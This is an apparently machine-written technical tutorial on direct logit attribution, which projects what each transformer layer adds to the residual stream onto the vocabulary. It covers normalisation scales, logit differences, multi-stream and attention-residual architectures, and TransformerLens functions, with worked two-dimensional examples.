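# Reading what a transformer layer adds to a prediction by projecting it onto the vocabulary

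## The residual stream and how a model turns vectors into token scores

Vocabulary projection is a technique for reading a language model's internal vectors. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, passes vectors through a stack of layers. At the end, it multiplies one of the resulting vectors by a large matrix to get a score for every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. The same multiplication works on any vector of the right length, so interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks compute their outputs, also apply the matrix to vectors from the middle of the network and look at which tokens score highest.

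One such vector is the layer delta, the change a single layer makes to the model's running total. A high score for "trumpet" in layer 20's delta sometimes means that layer 20 contributed "trumpet" to the prediction. To tell when it does, we need to know something about how the model builds the running total and what the scores mean.

### One position, from token to probability

A language model reads and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of typically fifty thousand or more. Given the text "Miles Davis plays the", an example from Northeastern's *Week 1*, a university course page on interpretability, the model has to score every token in the vocabulary as a continuation, and "trumpet" should score highest. In a decoder-only transformer, the design used by GPT and related models, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.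 The prediction therefore comes from the vector at the last position, which starts out representing "the".

The model first looks up the vector for "the" in the embedding matrix $W_E$, which holds one vector of $d$ numbers for each token. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) put $d$ at hundreds in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Some models then add a vector that encodes the token's position in the text. Models with rotary position encoding, a popular alternative, encode position elsewhere instead. We write the resulting vector as $h_0$.

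Every layer then makes two additions. Its attention block takes the vectors at this position and all earlier ones, computes a weight for each, and adds a weighted mixture of transformed copies to the vector at the current position. Information about "Miles Davis" can reach the position of "the" only by this route. The layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) uses the vector at the current position alone. It multiplies that vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix to get back to $d$ numbers, and adds the result. With $a_\ell$ for the attention output of layer $\ell$ and $m_\ell$ for the MLP output, the vector after the layer is

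$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell .$$

In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe an MLP that receives the vector after the attention output has been added to it. Northeastern writes the attention and MLP blocks as functions of the same input, an arrangement some models use. The equation above holds in both cases, though the value of $m_\ell$ differs.

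The vector that the model carries along at each position, and to which every layer adds its output, is the residual stream. The layer delta is the difference between the stream after a layer and before it:

$$\Delta_\ell = h_\ell - h_{\ell-1} = a_\ell + m_\ell .$$

After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row of $d$ numbers per token. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the whole output step as

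$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)\big),$$

where LN is the normalisation and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The scores before the softmax are the logits. The logit of a token is the dot product of that token's row of $W_U$ with the normalised vector: multiply the two entry by entry and add up the products. It comes out large when the vector extends far in the direction of the row. Vocabulary projection is this same dot product with some other internal vector in the place of the final one.

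### The final state as a sum

Because each layer only adds, the final state is a sum. Writing out $h_1 = h_0 + \Delta_1$, then $h_2 = h_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2$, and so on to the top gives

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell .$$

The identity is older than its use on language models. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) derives it for image-recognition networks, whose layers also add to their input. The equation only sums what the layers add, so it holds for every input but doesn't explain what any layer does.

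What makes it interesting is that matrix multiplication distributes over addition. Leave the final normalisation aside for a moment, and

$$W_U h_L = W_U h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} W_U \Delta_\ell ,$$

so the logit of "trumpet" is a sum of one number from the embedding and one number from each layer. Ferrando and colleagues carry the split further, down to individual attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block), and use it to measure what each component contributes directly to the logit of the predicted token. Once the score is a total with a known list of entries, asking which entry is the largest is the obvious next move.

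However, later entries depend on earlier ones. Layer 21 computes its output from a stream that already contains layer 20's delta, so changing $\Delta_{20}$ would generally change $\Delta_{21}$ too. Each entry in the sum measures only that layer's direct effect, the part that reaches the output without passing through later layers. The total effect also includes whatever later layers do in response.

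Whether the final state is a plain sum of the block outputs also depends on where the model normalises. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) explains that the original 2017 transformer normalises after each addition. This rescales the entire running total after every block, so the final state is no longer a plain sum. Most later models instead give each block a normalised copy of the stream and leave the stream itself unnormalised. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) notes that such models need one extra normalisation after the last layer to control the size of the output, which is the LN in the output formula. A more recent variant, Peri-LN, normalises each block's output as well as its input. According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), this keeps the size of the hidden states more regular. The sum still holds in Peri-LN if $a_\ell$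 and $m_\ell$ stand for the normalised outputs.

Some of the newest designs use more than one residual stream. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report of a recent language model, describes four parallel streams at each position, with learned mappings that redistribute information among them at every layer. The change in any one stream then includes information from the other three as well as the layer's new output. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a study of this kind of architecture, notes that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not apply directly. The equations here are for the single-stream case, which nearly all work on vocabulary projection has studied.

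### The two normalisations

Current models use one of two normalisation formulas. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain $\gamma$ and a learned offset $\beta$ to each entry:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-\mu)^2} .$$

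The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, argued that the subtraction of the mean does little of the useful work, and proposed a cheaper formula without it:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2} .$$

The vector (3, 1, −1, 1) has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, so with all gains at 1 and no offset, LayerNorm returns roughly (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0). Its root mean square is about 1.73, so RMSNorm returns roughly (1.73, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58). Apart from the offset, the two formulas agree whenever the mean is zero. The Llama models use RMSNorm, while GPT-2, which much of the early work on vocabulary projection studied, uses LayerNorm.

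The output of both formulas does not depend on the overall length of their input. Doubling every entry of $h_L$ also doubles the divisor, so the logits stay the same. The divisor depends on the whole state, and hence on every delta at once, which complicates the additive picture. Elhage and colleagues observe that only the division causes this problem, because subtracting the mean, multiplying by the gain and adding the offset are fixed operations that one can merge into the neighbouring matrix. The usual remedy is a frozen scale, which means keeping the divisor at its value from the real run.

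### Embedding and unembedding

$W_E$ and $W_U$ both hold one vector per token, and some models use the same matrix for both, which is called weight tying. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016) recommends tying because it improved prediction in experiments with recurrent networks, an older architecture. Tying also saves memory. In Pythia 70M, a very small open model with two separate matrices, the pair accounts for over 73% of all parameters, according to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026). At 2.8 billion parameters the share is about 9%, so saving memory is a weaker reason to tie them.

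Smaller models tend to tie their embedding and unembedding matrices, and larger models tend not to. GPT-2 ties them. Among newer models, *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as untied. Within the Qwen3 family, versions with up to 4 billion parameters tie their matrices, and those with 8 billion or more do not.

When a model has separate input and output matrices, the choice of which one to project internal vectors onto matters a great deal. Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's input vector with its output vector in an untied version of OLMo-1B, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.012, and it rose only to 0.574 after they fitted the best linear map from one set of vectors to the other. In that model, a layer that copied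 the input vector of "trumpet" into the stream would barely change the score of "trumpet" as the next token. Projecting a delta onto $W_E$ shows which input tokens it resembles. To see which output tokens' scores it raises, one projects it onto $W_U$.

A tied matrix both embeds input tokens and scores output tokens, but the output role seems to shape it more. After linear alignment, the tied OLMo-1B matrix had a similarity of 0.719 with the untied model's output matrix and 0.525 with its input matrix. The two versions were trained separately on different editions of the dataset, so tying may not account for all of the gap, though the tied matrix was also closer to the output matrix in a second pair of models.

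The unembedding matrix $W_U$ does not undo $W_E$, despite its name. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. Such a model can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, so the embedding of "Barack" should give a high score to "Obama" and not to "Barack". In a full model, the term $W_U h_0$ plays a similar role, supplying word-pair statistics that the layers don't.

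### Why a single logit means little

The softmax gives token $v$ the probability

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}} ,$$

where $z_v$ is its logit and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Add a constant $c$ to every logit and a factor $e^c$ appears above and below the line and cancels. With a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 5, 3 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and so do logits of 105, 103 and 101. Only differences between logits count. The difference between two of them is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a lead of 1 makes a token about 2.7 times as probable as its rival.

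Suppose a layer delta scores "trumpet" at 4, "piano" at 4 and "the" at 1. The layer does not favour "trumpet" over "piano", despite its score of 4. If all three scores had been 4, the layer would have had no direct effect on the prediction.

One common way around this is centring, which subtracts the average score over the vocabulary from every score. In the example the average is 3, and the centred scores are 1, 1 and −2. Another is to read only the difference between two chosen tokens, which here is 0 for "trumpet" against "piano". Ferrando and colleagues discuss this contrastive approach for a related family of methods that trace predictions back to input words. Their example is a sentence that begins "A report about the Impressionists", where the question is why the model continues with "has" instead of "have". A component that favours verbs in general raises both scores, so its effect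 cancels in the difference. Both corrections are linear, so the corrected scores of the embedding and the deltas still add up to the corrected total. The difference is usually easier to interpret, but it requires a sensible choice of second token. Centring avoids that choice but compares the token with an average over tens of thousands of tokens that were never plausible.

Layer contributions add up only in logits, not in probabilities. Raising one of three equal logits by 2 increases that token's probability from 0.33 to 0.79. If the token's logit already leads the other two by 5, the same increase raises its probability only from 0.987 to 0.998. A layer's effect on a token's probability therefore depends on what the other layers contribute to the logits.

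### Reading states and reading deltas

The practice of projecting internal vectors began with whole states. Lopardo and colleagues credit it to nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who in 2020 introduced the logit lens. The method takes the residual stream after some intermediate layer and treats it as if it were the final one:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell) .$$

In Northeastern's illustration with "Miles Davis plays the", the top token changes from "thing" to "jazz" to "horn" and finally to "trumpet" through successive layers.

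Elhage and colleagues started from the same linear structure in 2021 but took a different approach. They argued that "the residual stream isn't actually the fundamental object to study", because it is only the sum of what many heads and neurons have added to it. They multiplied out the weights to connect each part of that sum to the logits separately. They mostly analysed toy models with at most two attention layers and no MLPs, and they left normalisation out of the main equations. Their shift from studying the stream's state to studying individual contributions did not depend on those simplifications, and it leads to projecting layer deltas.

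Projecting the state and projecting the delta can produce quite different results at the same layer. Ignoring normalisation again, suppose the stream scores "trumpet" at 6 and "horn" at 3 before a layer, and the layer's delta scores them at −1 and 1. After the layer, the stream scores them at 5 and 4. The logit lens returns "trumpet" both before and after the layer, while the delta ranks "horn" first. "Trumpet" could also stay at the top of the logit lens for ten layers without any of them adding to its score, because an earlier layer put it there and no later layer has displaced it.

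We also have less reason to expect a delta to make sense as a list of words than an intermediate state. Training pushes the final state towards something $W_U$ can turn into a good prediction, and an intermediate state is at least a partial sum of that final state, but the model never applies $W_U$ to a single delta on its own. Simply subtracting one logit lens reading from the next doesn't give the projected delta either, because the logit lens divides each state by that state's own scale.

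## Computing what a layer adds and projecting it onto the vocabulary

The logit lens divides by a different number at each of two neighbouring layers, so the two readings are in different units. To score deltas in the same units, we divide all of them by the frozen scale. Researchers call the result direct logit attribution. The rest is subtraction and matrix multiplication, and all the vectors come from one run of the model.

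### The procedure

To find what layer $\ell$ contributed to the prediction at the last position of a prompt:

1. Run the model on the prompt and store ("cache") the stream before the layer, the stream after it, and the final state $h_L$.
2. Subtract the stream before the layer from the stream after it to get $\Delta_\ell$. To score the attention block and the MLP separately, store $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ during the run and treat each as a delta of its own.
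3. If the model uses LayerNorm, subtract the mean of the delta's entries from every entry. RMSNorm has no such step.
4. Divide by the frozen scale $s$, which is $\mathrm{RMS}(h_L)$ for RMSNorm and the standard deviation $\sigma(h_L)$ for LayerNorm.
5. Multiply each entry by the matching entry of the final normalisation's gain $\gamma$.
6. Multiply by $W_U$, which gives one score per token.
7. Centre the scores by subtracting their average over the vocabulary.
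8. Rank the tokens by score, or take the difference between two of them.

For a model with RMSNorm, steps 4 to 6 amount to

$$c_\ell = W_U\left(\gamma \odot \frac{\Delta_\ell}{s}\right), \qquad s = \mathrm{RMS}(h_L),$$

and for a model with LayerNorm, steps 3 to 6 amount to

$$c_\ell = W_U\left(\gamma \odot \frac{\Delta_\ell - \bar{\Delta}_\ell}{s}\right), \qquad s = \sigma(h_L),$$

where $\bar{\Delta}_\ell$ is the mean of the delta's entries. The embedding $h_0$ goes through the same steps as if it were one more delta.

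Omitting the scale $s$ distorts the results less than omitting the gain. At a given position, $s$ is the same positive number for every delta, so omitting it doesn't change how tokens rank for a given delta or how layers rank for a given token. We need $s$ to express the scores in logits and to compare prompts, since each prompt has its own scale. The gain stretches some coordinates more than others, so omitting it can change which token ranks first.

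### Why the contributions add up exactly

Take a model with LayerNorm, and suppose it also adds a bias $b_U$ to the logits, as some models do. The logits are

$$z = W_U\left(\gamma \odot \frac{h_L - \bar{h}_L}{s} + \beta\right) + b_U .$$

Now substitute $h_L = h_0 + \sum_\ell \Delta_\ell$. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so subtracting the mean from $h_L$ is the same as subtracting it from each term separately. Dividing by $s$, multiplying by $\gamma$ and multiplying by $W_U$ also act on each term separately, because once the run is over $s$ is just a number. This gives

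$$z = c_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} c_\ell + \big(W_U\beta + b_U\big),$$

where $c_0$ is the embedding's contribution. The term in brackets is the same for every prompt. With RMSNorm and no output bias it is zero. Many models also have bias vectors inside the attention and MLP blocks, but those are already part of the deltas and need their own entry only when we split a layer into smaller pieces.

The identity makes a good test of the code. Before centring, the contributions should add up to the model's actual logits. A gap larger than rounding error means that a term is missing or the normalisation is wrong.

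An exact total doesn't prove that the split among layers is the right one. Differences between successive logit lens readings also add up to the final logits, because the intermediate readings cancel, but they give each layer a different share. Each difference includes the layer's effect on the scale of everything already in the residual stream, an effect that freezing the scale leaves out. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that in GPT-2 models retrained to work without LayerNorm, where there is no scale to freeze, direct logit attribution gives each component's exact direct effect.

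### A two-dimensional example

Our example model has two dimensions, two layers and a vocabulary of three tokens. It uses RMSNorm with a gain of 1 and has no biases. The rows of $W_U$ are (1, 0) for token A, (0, 1) for B and (−1, −1) for C. The embedding is (1, −1), layer 1 adds (2, 3) and layer 2 adds (4, −1), so the final state is (7, 1). Its root mean square is $\sqrt{(49+1)/2} = 5$, so we divide every vector by 5.

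| Term | Vector | Divided by 5 | A | B | C | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, −1) | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Layer 1 | (2, 3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.6 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Layer 2 | (4, −1) | (0.8, −0.2) | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| Final state | (7, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) | 1.4 | 0.2 | −1.6 | 1.2 |

The last entry in each column is the sum of the entries above it. The softmax turns the final logits into probabilities of about 0.74 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.04 for C. Centring changes nothing here because the three token vectors sum to zero, which makes the average score zero for any delta. In a real model, the average score usually isn't zero.

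The model predicts A, and A leads B by 1.2. Layer 2 contributes most of the lead, the embedding contributes some, and layer 1 slightly reduces it.

Subtracting logit lens readings would give a different result. The lens divides the embedding by 1, the state after layer 1 by about 2.55 and the final state by 5, so A's lead over B is 2.0, then 0.39, then 1.2. By this measure, layer 1 reduces A's lead by 1.61 instead of 0.2. Most of that reduction occurs because layer 1 makes the stream longer, which shrinks the lead that the embedding had already given A.

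Normalising each delta by its own length is a mistake. It gives leads of 2.0, −0.39 and 1.71, which add up to 3.32, but the real lead is 1.2.

The gain can change a layer's top token. If the gain in this example were (2, 1) instead of (1, 1), layer 1 would score A at 0.8 and B at 0.6, so its top token would be A.

### Rankings and logit differences

Most published readings of deltas are lists of top tokens. In their survey of interpretability methods, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list the lack of any need for labelled data or extra training as an advantage of this approach. We also don't have to decide beforehand which tokens to look at, so the approach is a sensible first step when we have no hypothesis about a layer.

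However, a ranking doesn't show how large the scores are. Some token always comes first, even when a delta gives every token nearly the same score. The top of the list can also miss the main effect. In the example, layer 1's top token is B, with a score of 0.6, but its largest score in absolute value is −1.0, for C. Layer 1 mostly pushes C down, which we would see only by also printing the bottom of the list.

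Turning a delta's scores into probabilities adds another problem. The survey's formula multiplies an internal vector by the unembedding matrix and applies the softmax without normalising first. For layer 2 of the example, this gives A a probability of 0.99. With the normalisation scale included, the probability is 0.62. The survey reasonably omits normalisation throughout to keep its equations simple, but anyone who copies the formula will get confident-looking probabilities that depend mostly on the vector's length. Even 0.62 is only the probability A would have if every other contribution added equally to the three tokens' scores.

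A layer's contribution to a logit difference measures only how far that layer shifted the odds between two particular tokens. Layer 2's contribution of 1.0 multiplies the odds of A against B by about 2.7. The embedding's 0.4 multiplies them by 1.5, and layer 1's −0.2 multiplies them by 0.8. The product is about 3.3, which is the ratio of the final probabilities, 0.74 to 0.22.

How much each layer contributes to A's lead depends on the comparison token. A's lead over C is 3.0, of which 0.2 comes from the embedding, 1.4 from layer 1 and 1.4 from layer 2. Layer 1 contributes as much as layer 2 here, although it reduced A's lead over B. Both results are correct, because layer 1 raises A and B relative to C, but raises B slightly more.

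The same thing happens in trained models. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained very small transformers on sequences such as "John Mary John", where the correct continuation is the name that appears only once. The model had one attention layer with two heads, no MLP and no normalisation, so its logits were a plain sum with no scale to freeze. Adhikari projected each head's output onto four directions: the correct name, the incorrect name, their sum and their difference. The first head aligned most closely with the sum and the second with the difference.

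If we measured only the difference between the correct name and the incorrect one, the first head would appear to do very little. But the model also had to raise the two names in the prompt above the other four in the vocabulary. A version with a single head did only this, giving each of the two names a probability of about 0.5. Comparing the correct name with one that wasn't in the prompt would show the first head's contribution.

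The usual comparison in this task, "Mary" minus "John", still suits the question researchers tend to ask. In "John and Mary went to the shops, John gave a bag to", both names fit the grammar and appear in the prompt, so the difference isolates the model's choice between the two people. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), the annotated source code of an open-source interpretability library, uses this example and warns that choosing the tokens is "both important and difficult". It recommends also looking at a component's effect on the whole vocabulary. Reporting the difference against two or three alternative tokens seems like an easy extra precaution. Checking that the token is the intended one also helps, since most vocabularies treat "road" with a leading space and "road" without one as separate tokens.

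### When the subtraction gives something else

Everything so far assumes that subtracting one state from the next gives what the layer added. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) states this identity for transformers that normalise each block's input but not the residual stream itself. In other designs, including those of several recent open models, the difference may not equal what the layer added.

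**Parallel attention and MLP.** When both blocks read the same stream, as in the Pythia family, the subtraction still gives $a_\ell + m_\ell$, but the MLP has no access to $a_\ell$, so $m_\ell$ does not depend on it. In a sequential layer, the MLP reads a stream that already contains $a_\ell$, so part of $m_\ell$ is a response to the attention output, and scoring the two separately attributes that part to the MLP.

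**Normalisation after the block.** The original transformer normalises the running total after each addition. Write $v_\ell$ for the block's output and $s_\ell$ for the divisor at that point. With RMSNorm and a gain of 1, the new state is $(h_{\ell-1} + v_\ell)/s_\ell$, and the subtraction gives

$$h_\ell - h_{\ell-1} = \frac{v_\ell}{s_\ell} + \left(\frac{1}{s_\ell} - 1\right)h_{\ell-1} .$$

The second term is a multiple of the old stream and contains none of the block's output. If the first layer of the example worked this way, its divisor would be 2.55 and the subtraction would return about (0.18, 1.78), whereas the layer's own rescaled output is (0.78, 1.18). We can recover an exact sum by storing $v_\ell$ itself and dividing it by the scales of its own normalisation and all later ones, with each scale frozen at its real value. If the normalisations have gains, we also apply those at each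 normalisation.

OLMo 2 normalises the output of each block, not the residual stream, so it needs different treatment from BERT-style models, even though *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, a page of TransformerLens' documentation, lists both as "post-norm". As with Peri-LN, subtracting states works as usual, but anyone who stores block outputs instead needs the normalised outputs.

**Several mixed streams.** Hyper-connections keep $n$ parallel streams and mix them at every layer, as in Motif 3. The version in recent models is *mHC* (2025), short for manifold-constrained hyper-connections. The open-weight *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) series uses it. If $X_\ell$ is a matrix with one stream per row, the update in *Ablate and Rescue* is, in slightly different notation,

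$$X_\ell = R_\ell X_{\ell-1} + w_\ell f_\ell .$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the layer's output, a row of $d$ numbers. The column $w_\ell$ holds $n$ weights that set how much of the output goes to each stream, and the $n \times n$ matrix $R_\ell$ mixes the existing streams. Subtracting $X_{\ell-1}$ gives $(R_\ell - I)X_{\ell-1} + w_\ell f_\ell$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so the difference includes the effect of the mixing.

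Suppose a layer has two streams, (1, −1) and (3, 1), and replaces each with 80% of itself plus 20% of the other. Even if the layer outputs nothing, the first stream becomes (1.4, −0.6). Subtracting the old stream from the new one gives (0.4, 0.4), and projecting that difference would wrongly suggest that the layer's output raised both A and B.

The constraint in mHC partly solves this problem. It requires $R_\ell$ to have no negative entries and each of its rows and columns to sum to 1. Because the columns sum to 1, mixing doesn't change the total of the streams, which in the example is (4, 0) before and after. The layer therefore changes the total only by a multiple of $f_\ell$. If a model adds up its streams to form the final state, the ordinary procedure works on the total.

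For any other fixed weighting of the streams at the end, we can freeze the mixing matrices just as we freeze the scale. *Ablate and Rescue* does this in its experiments because the model computes its mixing weights afresh for each input. The matrices mix whole streams and leave the $d$ coordinates within each stream unmixed. Each row of $w_\ell f_\ell$ is therefore a multiple of $f_\ell$ and remains one through all the later mixing, so the layer's output reaches the final state in its original direction, multiplied by a single number. As long as that number is positive, the token ranking from $f_\ell$ needs no correction, but comparing layers requires the number. In the 781-million-parameter model trained for *Ablate and Rescue*, the weights $w_\ell$ grew with depth, so leaving them out would tend to make the later layers look weaker than they are.

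**Attention over earlier layers.** Attention residuals abandon the running sum. In the formulation of *Depth Memory* (2026), the input to layer $\ell$ is a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier outputs,

$$x_\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1} \alpha_{\ell,i}\, v_i ,$$

where $v_0$ is the embedding and $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$. A softmax produces the weights $\alpha_{\ell,i}$, so they are positive and sum to 1, and every layer has its own set. In an ordinary transformer all the weights are fixed at 1.

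Subtracting one layer's input from the next layer's input mostly shows how the weights changed. In the two-dimensional example, layer 1 receives the embedding (1, −1) and outputs (2, 3). If layer 2 weights these two vectors equally, its input is (1.5, 1). Subtracting layer 1's input gives (0.5, 2), which is half of layer 1's output minus half of the embedding. Because the weights must sum to 1, a new output can enter the average only by reducing the weight on older ones.

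Here it is better to store each output directly. If the model combines the outputs into one final vector with another weighted average, the contribution of layer $i$ is $v_i$ times its weight in that last average. Steps 3 to 8 then apply as before. The contributions again add up exactly, with the weights and the scale both frozen. In such a model, a layer that many later layers rely heavily on can still have almost no direct effect, because its weight in the last average is small.

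The drawback, as *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) points out, is that the model has to keep every earlier output in memory. A block version uses less memory by adding up the outputs within each group of layers and computing weights only between groups. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that uses this version with groups of four transformer layers. Within a group, outputs are again added to a running sum, so subtracting successive partial sums gives a layer's output. All the layers in a completed group share the same final weight.

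**Matrix-valued streams.** Mak and Flanigan (2025), in *Residual Matrix Transformers*, replace the vector at each position with a matrix. Blocks write to it by multiplying a data vector by a learned key vector to form a matrix, and they read from it with other key vectors. The subtraction still isolates what a layer wrote, but the result is a matrix and there is no single $W_U$ to multiply it by. The model's output step reads out $R$ vectors with $R$ keys $k_r$, multiplies each by its own unembedding matrix, and adds up the results. A layer's contribution follows the same route:

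$$c_\ell = \sum_{r=1}^{R} W_U^{(r)}\left(k_r^\top\, \Delta X_\ell\right),$$

where $\Delta X_\ell$ is the layer's addition after steps 3 to 5. Every operation is linear once the scale is frozen, so the exact sum survives. Mak and Flanigan compared the design with ordinary transformers at sizes from 46 million to 405 million parameters.

### Software

Several libraries can store a model's internal vectors as it runs. TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda created, also implements the later steps. Its current interface supports more than 9,000 open models in over 50 architecture families.

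The computation takes three function calls. The first, `run_with_cache`, runs the model and stores its activations. The second, `decompose_resid`, returns the embedding, the position vector if there is one, and the output of every attention block and MLP, so you don't need to subtract states. The third, `logit_attrs`, takes that stack of vectors, a token and, optionally, a comparison token. It looks up the token's unembedding vector and subtracts the comparison token's vector if there is one. It then subtracts each component's mean if the model uses LayerNorm, divides by the stored scale of the final normalisation, and takes the dot product of each scaled component with the unembedding vector or difference.

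The third call does not apply the gain, so the user has to have already "folded" it into $W_U$ by multiplying each column of the matrix by the matching entry of $\gamma$. Up to version 2, TransformerLens did this whenever it loaded a model. It also subtracted the average row from $W_U$, which centres the scores of every vector projected afterwards and makes step 7 unnecessary. Version 3.0 does neither by default and leaves the weights as published, so users now have to call `enable_compatibility_mode()` first. The TransformerLens documentation warns that raw weights produce "different (wrong) attributions", but `logit_attrs` does not check for them. Code written for version 2 and ported without enabling compatibility mode will run and return plausible numbers with the gain missing.

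Other tools need folding switched off. Tuned Lens, a library for reading intermediate states with learned corrections, applies the final normalisation itself, so its tutorial loads the model without folding to avoid applying the gain twice.

Folding moves the LayerNorm offset $\beta$ into the output bias, which `logit_attrs` doesn't include, so a token's attributions sum to its real logit minus its entry in that bias. The embedding term also needs the right scale. Gemma models multiply their embeddings by $\sqrt{d}$, as TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py* notes, and this factor is about 45 at a width of 2,048. The sum will be far off if the embedding is taken from the weight matrix without this factor. TransformerLens stores the embedding after scaling, so applying the factor again would be just as wrong.

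For the logit lens, the library uses a separate function that recomputes the scale for each intermediate state. Passing deltas through this function would normalise each one by its own length, which is the mistake that turned a lead of 1.2 into 3.32 in the example.

Correct output is also easy to misread. The documentation's introductory example is meant to find which attention layer of a tiny model contributes most to " road" after "Why did the chicken cross the", and it prints attention layer 3. The scores form a table of ten components by seven token positions. The code finds the index of the largest value in the whole table, which is 5, and uses it to look up a name in the list of ten components. But index 5 in the flattened table is the first component at the sixth position, which is the embedding of "cross". To find the attention layer with the largest contribution, the code would have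 to select the last position and leave out the two embedding terms before looking for the maximum.

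## How the final normalisation changes the reading

The final normalisation divides the residual stream by its overall size, so a layer can change a prediction in two ways. It can add a vector that favours some tokens over others, or it can change the divisor, which scales everything else in the stream up or down. Direct logit attribution holds the divisor fixed, so it measures only the first effect.

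### Removing a layer and renormalising

In the two-dimensional example, the final state is (7, 1), the scale is 5, and layer 2 accounts for 1.0 of A's lead of 1.2 over B in the projection. If we remove layer 2's vector from the sum, (3, 2) remains, with a root mean square of about 2.55. A's lead is then 1/2.55, or about 0.39. Removing layer 2 therefore lowers the lead by about 0.81, which is less than the 1.0 given by the projection.

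If the divisor had stayed at 5, the remaining lead would have been 0.2 and the drop exactly 1.0. But the removal nearly halves the divisor, which almost doubles the contributions of the embedding and layer 1. This offsets part of the loss, which is a simple form of self-repair.

To write this in general, let $D$ be one token's lead over another in the final state before normalisation, $\delta$ the part of that lead that comes from the layer, $s$ the real scale and $s'$ the scale without the layer. With RMSNorm and a gain of 1, the removal changes the lead by

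$$\frac{D}{s} - \frac{D-\delta}{s'} = \frac{\delta}{s} + (D-\delta)\left(\frac{1}{s} - \frac{1}{s'}\right).$$

The first term on the right is the layer's projected contribution. The second is the layer's effect on how much everything else contributes. For layer 2, the terms are 1.0 and −0.19.

For layer 1, the second term is larger. Removing the layer's output, (2, 3), from the final state leaves (5, −2), which has a scale of 3.81 and gives A a lead of 1.84. Layer 1 therefore reduces A's lead by 0.64, but the projection shows a reduction of only 0.2. We kept layer 2's output fixed, so none of the difference comes from later layers reacting to the removal.

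A single attention head or neuron in a large model usually changes the scale very little, but the second term multiplies that small change by the lead that all the other components have built up, which may be many times the component's own contribution. Components with small projections are therefore the most likely to get a misleading score. Checking them takes little compute, because subtracting a vector from the final state and normalising again doesn't require rerunning any layers.

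### Two meanings of "what the layer added"

Subtracting the logit lens reading before a layer from the one after it gives yet another number. For layer 1 it was −1.61, against −0.2 for the projected delta. Writing $s_\ell$ for the scale of the state after layer $\ell$, we can split the difference between readings in the same way:

$$\frac{W_U h_\ell}{s_\ell} - \frac{W_U h_{\ell-1}}{s_{\ell-1}} = \frac{W_U \Delta_\ell}{s_\ell} + \left(\frac{1}{s_\ell} - \frac{1}{s_{\ell-1}}\right) W_U h_{\ell-1} .$$

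For layer 1, the first term contributes −0.39 to A's lead. It differs from −0.2 only because the lens divides by 2.55 instead of 5. The second term contributes −1.22, all of it from shrinking the embedding's lead.

| Term | Projected, frozen scale | Removed, then renormalised | Difference of lens readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.4 | 0.31 | 2.0 |
| Layer 1 | −0.2 | −0.64 | −1.61 |
| Layer 2 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
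| Sum | 1.2 | 0.48 | 1.2 |

The embedding has no earlier reading to subtract, so its entry in the last column is its own lens reading. Both methods give 0.81 for layer 2 because it is the last layer, and the state before it is the final state with that layer taken out, but the methods differ for earlier layers.

Without normalisation, all three methods would give −1 for layer 1 and 5 for layer 2. They would also agree if the model always divided by the same constant, such as 5, which would give −0.2 and 1.0.

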